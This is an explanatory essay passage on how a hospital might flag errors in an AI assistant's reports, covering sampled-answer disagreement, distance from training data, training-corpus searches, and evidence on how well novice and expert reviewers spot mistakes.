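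All the measures in this section take their expectations from language models, either the assistant itself or others, and none uses an outside standard such as a patient's record, an experiment or a reviewer's knowledge. If every model has learned the same mistake, these measures will score the truth as more surprising than the mistake. So when a claim surprises the geriatrician, unanimous agreement among the models is not enough reason to overrule her.

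### Cost, long reports and agents

Generating ten answers takes ten times as much computation as generating one, before any grouping. To group them, the software compares each new answer with one member of every existing group, in both directions, which takes 18 comparisons if all ten answers agree and 90 if they all differ. Asking fewer times takes less computation but is more likely to miss an answer the assistant rarely gives. If the assistant's usual answer is wrong and it gives the right one 10% of the time, the right answer will be absent from 35% of sets of ten answers and 73% of sets of three.

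Suppliers can also limit what the hospital can measure. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) got only one candidate answer from GPT-5.4, so methods that compare several candidates could not work. A hospital could instead send the question ten times, but it might not control how random the answers are. When Parikh requested the least random setting, the request had no effect on 47 of the 105 models, including every Claude model and every GPT model since GPT-5. The entropies of two assistants may therefore differ only because of their settings, so the hospital needs a separate threshold for each assistant.

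Tan and colleagues propose a way to use a second model that takes less computation than other ways of comparing two models, which need 10 to 20 extra answers. The second model processes the assistant's answer once, and a small classifier examines the second model's internal activity for signs of error. On one set of self-consistent errors, adding a large Llama model to a classifier that examined only the answering model raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.88. To train the classifier, the hospital would need access to the second model's internal activity and a collection of answers that people had already marked right or wrong.

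Long outputs are harder to compare because two reports can agree on some claims and differ on others, or cover different topics. To address this, Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 factual claims and had a model write questions that each claim could answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and they averaged the entropy across each claim's questions. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. But a hospital report with 30 claims and two questions per claim would need 180 extra answers. The method also checks only what the report contains, so it can't detect that the assistant left out a group of patients.

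Two runs of an agent, an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, can reach the same result by different routes. If each of 20 steps independently has a 95% chance of matching the usual choice, only 36% of runs will match it at every step, so comparing runs step by step would cause many false alarms. Some variation also comes from outside the agent, as when a database returns different records an hour later. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* classifies such noise as aleatoric, or irreducible, from the agent's point of view at that step.

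Comparing results is better. If the hospital asks an agent to correct its prescription records, it can run the agent several times on separate copies of the database and compare the final tables. Any record that differs between runs goes to a reviewer before the live database changes. Some actions, such as sending a letter to a patient, can't be tried on a copy. For these, the software can ask the agent several times what it would do next, group the proposals by effect, and hold the action if the effects differ. This is slower, and it still lets an action through if the agent makes the same mistake every time.

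## Distance from the training data

Comparing answers can't reveal a mistake that all the models share. Another approach is to compare the output with the training data. A model should be most reliable on the kind of material it learned from, so an output far from that material may deserve a closer check.

People use "far from the training data" to mean three things. The input may be unlike the training data, as when the hospital's records describe patients over 80 and the assistant learned mostly about younger people. The output's wording may be unlike the training data, as when a report contains a phrase nobody has written before. Or the output may make a claim that the training data doesn't contain, even if the wording is ordinary. The report on falls could combine unusual records, ordinary prose and a claim that appears nowhere in the training text. A reviewer needs to know which of these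 a score measures, because unfamiliar records need a different check than a new claim does.

### Distance inside a model

A neural network turns each input into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called features, which serve as the coordinates of a point. Inputs that the network treats alike have similar features, so their points lie close together. The software measures how unusual a new input is by computing how far its point lies from those of the training examples.

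Ordinary distance is a poor measure because some features vary much more than others. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. If *z* is the new point, μ the average of the training points, and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together, the squared distance is:

$$D^2(z) = (z-\mu)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)$$

Suppose there are only two features, which are uncorrelated, average zero and have variances of 4 and 1. The formula then divides the square of each feature by its variance:

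$$D^2(4,0) = \frac{4^2}{4} + \frac{0^2}{1} = 4 \qquad\qquad D^2(0,3) = \frac{0^2}{4} + \frac{3^2}{1} = 9$$

The point (0, 3) is nearer to the centre than (4, 0) in straight-line distance, but it is more unusual because it is three standard deviations away and (4, 0) is only two. If the training examples come in classes, such as notes from different wards, the software computes a centre for each class and uses the distance to the nearest centre.

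*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) reports that this method often fails on unfamiliar inputs that resemble the training data in meaning. ("OOD" stands for out-of-distribution, the usual term for data from outside the training distribution.) The paper's remedy, relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts a background distance. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) writes it as:

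$$\text{RMD}_k(z) = \text{MD}_k(z) - \text{MD}_0(z)$$

Here MD*ₖ* is the distance to class *k*, and MD₀ is the distance to all the training data, ignoring classes. Suppose the two-feature example describes notes from the geriatric ward, and the hospital's notes as a whole have the same centre but variances of 16 and 1. With squared distances, (4, 0) scores 4 − 1 = 3 and (0, 3) scores 9 − 9 = 0, so their order reverses. The second feature might be note length. If length varies as much within the ward as across the hospital, it doesn't help determine whether a note belongs to the ward.

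The relative version raised AUROC by up to 15% on genetic data. But in the example, it gives a score of zero to a note three standard deviations from everything the hospital has written. *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that the relative version relies on statistical assumptions that often fail on other data sets, and that it works less well with many features because correlations are then hard to estimate.

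*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) makes no assumption about the shape of the data. It scales every feature vector to the same length, measures the distance from the new point to the training points, and uses the distance to the *k*-th closest as the score. With *k* = 5, a single odd training example nearby isn't enough to give a new input a low score. Suppose an assistant learned from equal numbers of patients aged about 5 and about 85, and ignore the scaling step. The average age is 45, so a 45-year-old has a Mahalanobis distance of zero from the mean, although the closest training patients are about 40 years younger or older.

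All three methods need a model's features, which suppliers of closed models don't usually release. The hospital could compute features with an open model instead, but the distances would then reflect what that model treats as similar.

### Why unfamiliar inputs can look familiar

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the whole approach is mistaken because it measures whether an input produces unusual features or an uncertain prediction, and neither is the same as coming from a different distribution. They trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Mahalanobis distance distinguished the dogs from images of the three trained classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. The network's training had not required it to tell dogs from cats, so it gave them similar features.

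Similarly, a model trained to predict which ward a note came from probably won't learn to represent the dose of a drug, so a note with ten times the normal dose could look ordinary.

Li and colleagues tested how much of the problem a better distance formula could solve by training a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. No real detector has this advantage, since nobody knows in advance what the unfamiliar inputs will be. Even so, the classifier couldn't fully separate the two on difficult image sets. Larger models reduced this error slowly, and the largest, trained on images from across the internet, still had an error of over 5%. Using only the most relevant features improved detection with Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the best features for detecting one kind of unfamiliar image made it worse at detecting others.

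Uncertainty did no better on text. Li and colleagues took a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another and set an uncertainty threshold that accepted 95% of familiar examples. The same threshold accepted over 95% of examples from one unfamiliar data set and over 92% from another. Ensembles have a related problem, because the plausible models come to agree with one another as the training data grow, even though unfamiliar inputs remain.

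An unfamiliar input may not need flagging. Li and colleagues point out that a medical model should ideally handle images from a different hospital, not just mark them as different. When they trained an image model to be uncertain about outliers, its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images dropped by over 10%. Distance from the training data is at best a reason for the reviewer to ask whether the assistant's skill extends to the new case.

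### High likelihood for unfamiliar data

Another approach is to train a generative model on the data and treat unlikely inputs as unfamiliar, which is what perplexity does for text. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that this approach can fail. They trained three types of generative model on photographs of common objects, such as dogs, trucks and horses. The models gave a higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers than to the kind of photographs they had learned from.

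A year later, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggested that the most likely data need not be typical. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the single most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, with a surprisal of 51 bits. A sequence with 70 heads has a surprisal of 88 bits, but there are so many sequences with about 70 heads that nearly every real run is one of them. An input can therefore be suspicious because its likelihood is too high. The paper proposes comparing new data with the usual range of likelihoods, and this detected the unfamiliar images in several of the difficult cases. For text, a two-sided threshold could catch a report that repeats one stock sentence, while an upper limit on perplexity would let it through.

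*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that the failure is most common when the unfamiliar data are simpler than the training data. A photograph of a house number probably has more plain areas than one of a horse, and plain areas are easy to predict.

Li and colleagues make the more basic objection that an input's likelihood under the training distribution isn't enough to tell whether it came from a different one. By Bayes' rule, that also depends on how likely the input would be under the other distribution. Suppose familiar measurements average 0 and unfamiliar ones average 2, both following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Among familiar measurements, 2 and −2 are equally unlikely. But 2 is about 7 times as likely among unfamiliar measurements as among familiar ones, while −2 is about 400 times less likely. The same issue arose with the random 20-digit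 number.

In one test, a model deliberately made to fit the familiar data less closely was better at detecting unfamiliar images. So a generative model that fits a hospital's records more closely may not be better at detecting unusual ones.

### Searching the training text

If the training text is public, software can search it directly. It builds an index called a suffix array, which lists every position in the text, sorted by the words that follow. This puts all occurrences of a phrase next to one another in the list, and the software finds them by repeatedly halving the range it searches. For 4 trillion tokens, this takes about 42 steps.

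In *QuCo-RAG*, Min, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a tool called infini-gram to count names and phrases in 4 trillion tokens within milliseconds. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) introduced OLMoTrace, which finds training documents that contain passages from a model's output word for word. A reviewer could use it to see whether a sentence in a report came from a medical journal or a supplement shop.

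Small changes in wording can make exact matching fail. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but on snippets of more than 15 it scored 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method on a measure of how highly each ranked the true source. The new names split the code into short fragments that many documents share. The same problem occurs in medical prose, where "the drug halved falls" and "treated patients fell half as often" make the same claim with hardly a word in common.

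Exact phrases are also often missing from the training text for no important reason. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, searched the 1.3 trillion tokens used to train the RedPajama models for sequences from a set of ordinary questions. They found no match for 21% of the four-token sequences and 44% of the five-token ones. One missing phrase was "asked king to send him".

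### Whether coverage predicts false statements

Models know more about things that appear often in their training data. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data, on four-option multiple-choice questions. The table compares questions about the subjects that appear most often with questions about subjects that appear exactly once.

| OLMo 2 model | Frequent subjects | Subjects seen once |
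|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 86.5% correct | 53.6% correct |
| 32 billion parameters | 92.2% correct | 68.2% correct |

The difference can be even larger in small models. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) found that a model with 209 million parameters got 80% of facts right if they occurred at least 1,024 times in its training data, and 15% if they occurred less often. But *LMEnt* (2025) reports that models forgot some facts that had appeared over a thousand times and learned some that had appeared ten times or fewer.

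There is a theoretical reason to expect errors on rare facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses an estimate from Alan Turing, in which the share of observations seen exactly once approximates the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in a training set appear once, about 20% of the birthdays the model encounters later will be missing from the training set, and the model can't infer them from any pattern. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argues that, under certain assumptions, a model whose probabilities match those of the real world must therefore produce false facts at roughly this rate. *Innovation* (2026) restates the result to say that the rate of false statements approximately equals the total probability of everything absent from the training data.

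This theory concerns average rates, so reviewers can't use it to identify which statement is false. It also covers arbitrary facts, such as birthdays. A drug's effect isn't arbitrary in that way, because a model could predict the effect of a new blood-pressure drug reasonably well from those of similar drugs.

Phrase counts are a weak way to find individual errors. Zhang and colleagues had RedPajama models answer three sets of questions. On the two sets where the models answered from memory, the frequency of a question's phrases in the training text predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of about 0.6. The probability the model gave its own answer predicted this better. Very common answers were often wrong because they were stock phrases, and some were "Q:", the marker that introduced each question.

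Adding the counts to the model's own probability raised error-detection accuracy from 64% to about 73% on the harder set answered from memory, but by less than one percentage point on trivia. Guessing would give 50%. The size of the gain on the harder set is uncertain because the results varied so much between runs, and part of that gain came from catching the "Q:" answers.

Counting how often names appear together in the training text is more promising. Min and colleagues had a small model extract the pairs of names that each sentence connects, such as a film and its director. If the two never appeared within 1,000 tokens of each other in the training text, the software looked up the answer and rewrote the sentence. In one case, this caught the wrong name for a film's director, which the model had given with high confidence. With this method, OLMo 2 models' accuracy on questions was 5 to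 12 percentage points higher than with the best alternative.

That result depends on the lookup and rewriting as well as the warning, so it doesn't show how often a missing pair means a false claim. Min and colleagues also stress that the test works in only one direction. A missing pair is a warning, but finding two names together doesn't confirm the claim, because they can appear together for many reasons.

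Coverage may be most useful for judging inputs. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, compared the abbreviations in hospital notes with those in public training data. "AVSS", meaning no fever and stable vital signs, appeared 10,766 times in one collection of discharge notes, but it had that meaning in only an estimated 12 documents in Dolma, a training set of over 2 trillion tokens. Of the models tested on it, only Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got it right. On a second set of abbreviations, the correlation between frequency and accuracy ranged from 0.56 to 0.72 across models. The hospital could list the abbreviations in its own notes, search for them in public training data, and have a reviewer check how the assistant interprets the rare ones.

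Asking a model to judge its own answers is no substitute for this. On subjects in its training data, the largest model that Ye and colleagues tested correctly judged whether its answers were right about 80% to 84% of the time. On events after its release, its judgments were correct about 54% of the time, close to guessing. The questions about later events may exaggerate the problem, because they included only questions that the models had repeatedly failed to answer in another form.

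### Familiar falsehoods and new truths

A model's false claim may or may not appear in its training data. *HALoGEN* (2025) traced several kinds of error to likely training data. Depending on the model, 38% to 72% of the nonexistent software packages it recommended had names that appeared in that data. Some were private modules in someone's project, and others were parts of a real package. When models described meetings between historical figures whose lives never overlapped, the two names rarely appeared in the same document. When models gave the wrong university for an American senator, the right one was often in the data.

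The invented meetings show why new combinations of familiar parts look ordinary. Both names appear often in the training data, as do sentences about famous people meeting. A measure based on features or short phrases will rate an invented meeting as unsurprising unless the measure represents the connection between the two people. Searching for pairs of names helps here, but a medical claim usually connects more than two things. A thousand drugs, a hundred outcomes and ten groups of patients make a million combinations, and most will be missing from any training text, whether or not the drug works.

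Common misconceptions look familiar because people repeat them. Jia and colleagues examined 12 disputed medical claims. Among the Dolma documents that took a side on each claim, 61% supported the claim that fluoridated water raises the risk of cancer, and 66% supported magnet therapy for arthritis. None of the three tested models with public training data denied either claim. The share of documents supporting a claim predicted the models' answers better than the number of supporting documents.

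| Output | Wording | Claim in training text | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some blood-pressure drugs make older patients dizzy | Ordinary | Common | Yes |
| Fluoridated water causes cancer | Ordinary | Common | No |
| Two people who lived centuries apart met | Ordinary | Absent | No |
| A new trial's correct result | Ordinary | Absent | Yes |

Checking the wording would flag none of these, and searching for the claim would flag one false output and one true one. A new discovery is by definition absent from the training text, so if the hospital wants its assistant to make discoveries, this measure will wrongly flag every correct one.

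The report that the drug cuts falls by half reads like many other reports of drug trials, so its prose is close to the training data. The geriatrician's prior of 2% comes from what she knows about the drug, which the distance between texts doesn't measure. Searching for the drug's name near the word "falls" could mislead her. If thousands of articles warn that the drug makes patients fall, the search will return thousands of matches, which will make the claim look well supported even though they contradict it.

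A better method would sort the matching documents by what they claim, as Jia and colleagues did with a language model. If 20 articles report fewer falls and 980 report more or no change, the assistant's finding of fewer falls goes against most of the matching documents in its training data. That would resemble the geriatrician's expectation and give her a reason to check. But the share of documents measures how popular a claim is, which can be far from expert opinion, as the figures on fluoride show.

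### When the training data are unavailable or only part of the story

Most companies don't publish their training data, so a hospital that uses a closed assistant can't search it. A public collection can be a rough substitute because large training sets overlap. Min and colleagues used OLMo 2's training text to check answers from OpenAI's GPT-5-chat and got 5.5 and 8.7 percentage points more answers right than the best alternative on two sets of questions. But a company may have licensed medical journals that no public collection includes. Public collections also go out of date. Jia and colleagues found no mention of COVID in C4, a widely used set of web pages, because it predates the disease.

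Even a complete copy of the text a model first learns from would leave out much of what shapes a modern assistant. Many models then go through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. They therefore learn partly from their own attempts, which appear in no published collection. Ye and colleagues compared versions of OLMo 2 that had first learned from the same text. On school mathematics problems that neither had seen, the 7-billion-parameter version further trained only on worked examples got 18% right on its first attempt, and the version with reinforcement learning got 74%. The problems were equally far from the original text for both versions, so distance couldn't have predicted the difference.

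Whether a model had seen a problem mattered much less. The version with reinforcement learning solved 80% of the problems in its training set, 6 percentage points more than it solved of unseen problems. For the model with 32 billion parameters, the gap was 2.5 points. Distance from the training data is therefore a better warning of errors in facts, which a model must have encountered somewhere, than of errors in reasoning it can apply to new cases.

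An assistant may also read documents or search the web while it works. A claim absent from its training data could then come from a trial report the hospital has just supplied, and the reviewer should check that report instead of counting phrases.

A hospital without access to the training data could measure distance from its own checked cases. It would use an open model to compute features of past inputs, store them, and find the closest ones to each new input. Suppose reviewers have confirmed 95% of the assistant's reports on patients under 65 but have never checked one on patients over 80. If the features capture age, the report on falls will have no close neighbours, and the reviewer will know that the 95% figure comes from younger patients.

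## How novice and expert reviewers differ

Unlike likelihood, disagreement and distance scores, a reviewer's own expectation depends on what the reviewer knows. What they can do about a high score on any of the four measures also depends on their knowledge.

### Two ways for a novice to be wrong

Suppose the hospital's assistant reports that the blood-pressure drug often makes patients over 80 dizzy when they stand up. This is true, and the geriatrician has seen it many times. The analyst has never heard of it and had given it a 5% chance, so the report scores 4.3 bits for him. That is above the hospital's 3-bit threshold, so the score triggers a false alarm and the report goes for checking.

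The report that the drug cuts falls by half has a surprise score of only 1.7 bits for the analyst, because nothing he knows makes it unlikely. If it is false, he has missed an error that the geriatrician, for whom it scores 5.6 bits, would have sent for checking. A miss is more dangerous than a false alarm. When the analyst has a true claim checked, he learns something about the drug, but he learns nothing from a miss and can go on making the same mistake.

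Signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing such decisions, separates a reviewer's ability to tell wrong outputs from correct ones from their general readiness to flag things. It measures the ability as:

$$d' = z(\text{share of wrong outputs flagged}) - z(\text{share of correct outputs flagged})$$

Here *z* of a share is the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area below it, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(70%) is 0.52. Suppose 20 of 100 reports are wrong. The geriatrician flags 14 of the wrong reports and 8 of the 80 correct ones, which gives a *d′* of 1.8. The analyst flags 8 of the wrong reports and 24 of the correct ones, which gives a *d′* of 0.27.

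The analyst could become more suspicious until he also caught 14 of the wrong reports. But if his *d′* stayed at 0.27, he would then flag 48 of the correct ones too. Lowering his threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms. To reduce both, he needs to know more or get information from another source.

### Surprising findings and failed replications

Those numbers are invented, and few studies have directly measured how well reviewers' surprise picks out AI errors. The best-measured analogue is replication research, in which scientists repeat a published study with new data to see whether the result holds. People have to decide how much to trust a finding before anyone has repeated it, much as a reviewer has to decide how much to trust an AI output.

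It is only an analogue, because a flawed method can give the same wrong answer twice, and a sound finding can fail to replicate if the second study differed in an important way. Journals have also already screened the findings, and an AI assistant may make different mistakes from a scientist.

The Open Science Collaboration (2015), in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals. Of the 97 that had originally reported a positive result, 35 produced a statistically significant result in the same direction when repeated. Effects rated more surprising were less likely to replicate (rank correlation −0.244).

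This link is weak. If the chance of replication fell in a straight line from the least surprising finding to the most surprising, the coefficient would mean that about 46% of the less surprising half replicated and about 26% of the more surprising half. Checking only the more surprising half would catch 58% of the failures, compared with 50% for a random half. Failed findings would be about 1.6 times as likely as replicated ones to be in the more surprising half (the likelihood ratio).

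The original study's p-value was a slightly better guide, with a correlation of −0.327. A p-value is the chance of data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no effect. The ratings may also understate how useful surprise is as a guide. Raters already know the published effect when they judge how surprising it is, and Fischhoff's work on hindsight suggests that this makes the effect seem more expected than it was.

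People do better when they state a probability that a finding will replicate. Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting replicability*, pooled forecasts for 103 findings from four replication projects, including 40 from the psychology project. Researchers first gave a probability for each finding in a survey, then traded contracts in a prediction market. Each contract paid one token if the finding replicated and nothing if it didn't, so its price served as the group's forecast. If a forecast of 50% or more counts as a prediction of success, the average survey answer was right for 66% of the findings and the final market price for 73%. Of the 103 findings, 51 replicated, and coin tosses would have been right about half the time.

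The researchers were too trusting. On average, they gave the findings a 61% chance of replicating, but 49% replicated. A reviewer with the same bias would tend to miss problems. The researchers' accuracy also varied between projects. Their survey answers were right for 86% of 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, but for only 58% of the 40 psychology findings. Predicting that all 40 would fail to replicate would have been right 63% of the time.

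People with no special training do somewhat worse, but still better than chance. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020) asked 233 people without a psychology doctorate to predict whether 27 well-known findings would replicate. Those who read only a short description were right 59% of the time. Those also told how strong the original evidence was, in phrases such as "moderate evidence", were right 67% of the time. If false alarms and misses were equally common, the added information raised *d′* from 0.46 to 0.88. The Association for Psychological Science's *It Doesn't Take a Scientist To See Through Implausible Research* quotes the three researchers' conclusion that counterintuitive findings are the least likely to replicate.

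*Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (Wintle, Smith and colleagues, 2023) tested a more elaborate procedure, which also produced accurate forecasts. Twenty-five people with relevant expertise worked in five groups, each assessing the same 25 claims. Participants studied a claim alone for about 15 minutes and recorded a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate for the probability that it would replicate. They then saw one another's anonymous estimates and reasons, discussed them for about another 15 minutes, and gave a final estimate in private. They were right 84% of the time, and those who considered a wider range of reasons were more accurate.

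That figure may overstate how well people can judge such claims, because the claims came from well-known replication projects with public results and the participants were about to attend a conference on improving psychological science. Wintle and colleagues removed ten claims that had attracted media attention and asked people not to join the discussion of a claim if they knew its outcome, but some participants may have partly remembered an outcome.

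*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger forecasting exercise that avoided most of this problem, because independent teams carried out the replications as part of the same programme. The forecasts covered 3,000 papers, and 37 of these had a suitable replication to compare them with. Prediction markets were right for 73% of the 37, and structured groups for 68%.

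The table converts each accuracy into the likelihood ratio of a forecast, assuming that false alarms and misses are equally common.

| Forecasters | Findings | Correct | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople with a description | 27 | 59% | 1.4 |
| Laypeople also told the strength of evidence | 27 | 67% | 2.0 |
| Researchers, survey (Gordon and colleagues) | 103 | 66% | 1.9 |
| Researchers, market (Gordon and colleagues) | 103 | 73% | 2.7 |
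| Structured groups (Wintle and colleagues) | 25 | 84% | 5.3 |
| Structured groups (Mody and colleagues) | 37 | 68% | 2.1 |
| Market (Mody and colleagues) | 37 | 73% | 2.7 |

A ratio of 2 is useful when about half of all claims fail, which is the usual rate in this field. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, retested claims from 164 papers and found that 49% of the papers held up. At that rate, a doubt with a ratio of 2 raises the probability of failure from about 50% to 67%.

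A good AI assistant might be wrong only 10% of the time. Suppose a reviewer reads 1,000 of its outputs and judges 67% of them correctly, with the same accuracy on correct and wrong outputs. She flags 67 of the 100 wrong outputs and 297 of the 900 correct ones, so she misses 33 errors and 82% of her flags are false alarms. She still does better than picking 364 outputs at random, which would catch about 36 errors. At this level of skill, a reviewer's doubts can help decide which outputs to check first, but they can't replace checking.

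### Beginners and experienced researchers

The studies above used different findings, so they can't show whether experts beat novices on the same task. Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024) compared the two groups directly in *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*. They recruited 88 beginners, nearly all undergraduates at one American university, and 98 more experienced people, mostly graduate students or early-career researchers. The experienced participants had published eight papers on average and scored 11.9 out of 22 on a quiz about statistics and research methods, compared with 6.6 for the beginners.

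Both groups judged 100 claims from preprints, which are papers that haven't been peer reviewed. They estimated each claim's chance of replicating, discussed it with others of similar experience, and estimated again. For 29 of the claims, the programme later completed a replication large enough to be informative.

Experienced participants were no more accurate than beginners, although Marcoci and colleagues had predicted that they would be. After discussion, beginners put 69% of their estimates on the correct side of 50%, and experienced participants 61%. On a second measure, which subtracts the distance between the estimate and the outcome from 1, beginners averaged 0.58 and experienced participants 0.57.

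Neither group did much better than they would have by predicting that every claim would replicate, which would have been right for 19 of the 29 claims (66%). Giving every claim a 100% chance of replicating would also have scored 0.66 on the second measure, because that measure rewards overconfidence. The correlation between estimates and outcomes was 0.18 for beginners and 0.25 for experienced participants, and with so few claims, both correlations could be due to chance. A forecast based only on the original p-values classified 76% of the claims correctly.

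Experience may have mattered where the task was clearest, in the 16 replications for which researchers collected fresh data instead of reusing an existing data set. Experienced groups were right 72% of the time on these, and beginner groups 63%. Beginners were also more trusting across all 100 claims, with estimates after discussion averaging 64%, compared with 59% for experienced groups. The gap is small, but it fits the idea that novices find too much plausible.

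The study tested expertise in judging research, not in the subjects of the claims, which included humour among Italians in lockdown and the severity of COVID-19 in older Mexican adults. Marcoci and colleagues doubt that anyone is an expert in all of these subjects. The geriatrician's advantage over the analyst, by contrast, is her knowledge of the subject, in this case what the drug does to patients like these.

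Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017), in *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, asked 138 experts and 58 trainees to predict the results of the first replications from a project that was repeating well-known mouse experiments. On average, participants gave a 75% chance that a replication would again find a statistically significant effect, but none of the five replications with results did.

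Benjamin and colleagues scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). Lower scores are better. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, while a 75% forecast for an experiment that fails scores 0.56. On the three experiments that both groups judged, experts averaged 0.43 and trainees 0.51 when forecasting statistical significance. Experts did better than trainees, but much worse than if they had always answered 50%.

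Experts did worse on experiments close to their own work, scoring 0.61 on those and 0.52 on others (lower is better), though this difference could be chance. They were also more confident about the experiments close to their work, giving a probability of at least 75% in 63% of those forecasts, compared with 51% of the others. More confident forecasters were less accurate. Experts with a higher h-index, a measure based on citations of a researcher's papers, were somewhat more accurate.

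Because every replication failed, this study can't show whether a researcher who predicted failure could tell good experiments from bad ones or was pessimistic about all of them. It measures how often researchers missed a failure, but not how often they wrongly predicted one. The experts may also have been right about the original findings but wrong about how easily another laboratory could repeat the work, since the project had trouble obtaining the original materials. Even so, the study is a reason not to let reviewers accept results unchecked just because they know the topic.

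The BrainBench and *AutoDiscovery* results point the same way, since self-rated expertise or familiarity made little difference in either.

### Predicting a result that nobody has seen

People who forecast replications have a large advantage over a reviewer who fills in a form before the assistant reports. The forecasters have read the original result, usually with its sample size and p-value, while the reviewer's prior has to come from knowledge of the subject alone.

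Viganola, Buckles and colleagues (2021), in *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*, show how much harder that can be. A programme run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, planned an online game to test theories about when groups innovate. Before anyone knew the results, 39 people, most of them academic researchers, forecast whether the data would support each of 22 hypotheses. A hypothesis counted as supported if the likelihood ratio favoured it over a stated alternative by at least 10 to 1.

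The data supported six of the 22. The average survey forecast was 54%, and its rank correlation with the outcomes was 0.14. The market's correlation was somewhat higher, at 0.31, but neither correlation was distinguishable from chance. People who rated themselves as more expert in the topic made errors of the same size as everyone else's.

With only 22 hypotheses, the study could have missed a moderate amount of skill. Market prices averaged over the second half of the trading period had a correlation of 0.48, which suggests that the traders had some relevant knowledge. The task was also unusual, since few people have practice predicting whether a result will pass a particular Bayesian threshold in a new game. But a hospital that asks for priors should expect many to be poor, particularly on questions where nobody has seen similar cases resolved.

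Early expectations can still be useful. A reviewer can record a prior before seeing the output, then separately assess the strength of its evidence, as the better-informed laypeople did in the study by Hoogeveen and colleagues. The analyst may not know whether a drug could halve falls, but he can learn that a finding based on 30 patients deserves more doubt than one based on 3,000. Such knowledge applies across subjects and is much quicker to teach than geriatrics.

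### Whether an expectation survives the AI's answer

A good prior helps only if the reviewer still relies on it after reading the output. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) measured this tendency in 27 radiologists with different amounts of experience. The radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a standard category of suspicion while seeing a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

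| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

When the assistant's suggestion was right, the three groups were almost equally accurate. A hospital that judged its reviewers by their overall results with a mostly reliable assistant would therefore see little difference between them. The difference appears only when the assistant is wrong, and catching those mistakes is the reason for having a reviewer. Even the most experienced readers got more than half of these cases wrong.

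In the COVID-19 study, beginners also shifted their estimates about five percentage points more than experienced participants did after hearing from others, and they became more certain. These shifts tended to be in the right direction. Marcoci and colleagues suggest that beginners gain more from discussion because each of them has only part of the relevant knowledge. Experienced participants hardly changed their estimates, which could reflect sound judgement or stubbornness.

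A novice's readiness to change their mind helps if the source is reliable on the point in question and does harm otherwise. A reviewer can't assume that an AI output is reliable on that point, because that is what they have to judge. Writing down a prior doesn't stop the analyst from deferring to the assistant, but software can compare the output with the prior whether or not he still believes it. For novices especially, the software should use the recorded number to decide whether to send an output for checking, rather than asking them afterwards whether they are still surprised.

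### What a warning adds

An automated warning could in principle make up for knowledge the novice lacks. However, *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (Center for Open Science, 2026) reports that none of three automated methods consistently predicted which published claims would replicate, while human forecasters were reasonably accurate.

Newer systems have improved, but unevenly. Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* describes a public competition that began in 2025. In the first round, none of the ten teams beat the Brier score of 0.25 that an uninformed forecast gets. All 15 teams beat it in the second round, but only eight of 15 did in the third, which used claims about health behaviour. The best models' rankings were still informative in the third round, since 61% of the claims they rated highest replicated,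 compared with 29% of those they rated lowest. But their most confident forecasts were overconfident, which is a problem for novice reviewers because they have little besides the stated confidence to judge them by.

Whether a warning helps also depends on what it flags. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023), 30 programmers worked with AI-written code, using a tool that had three versions. One highlighted nothing, one highlighted tokens the model had given a low probability, and one highlighted tokens that a separate system predicted a programmer would edit. Highlighting likely edits helped people finish faster and make more targeted changes, but highlighting low-probability tokens was no better than highlighting nothing.

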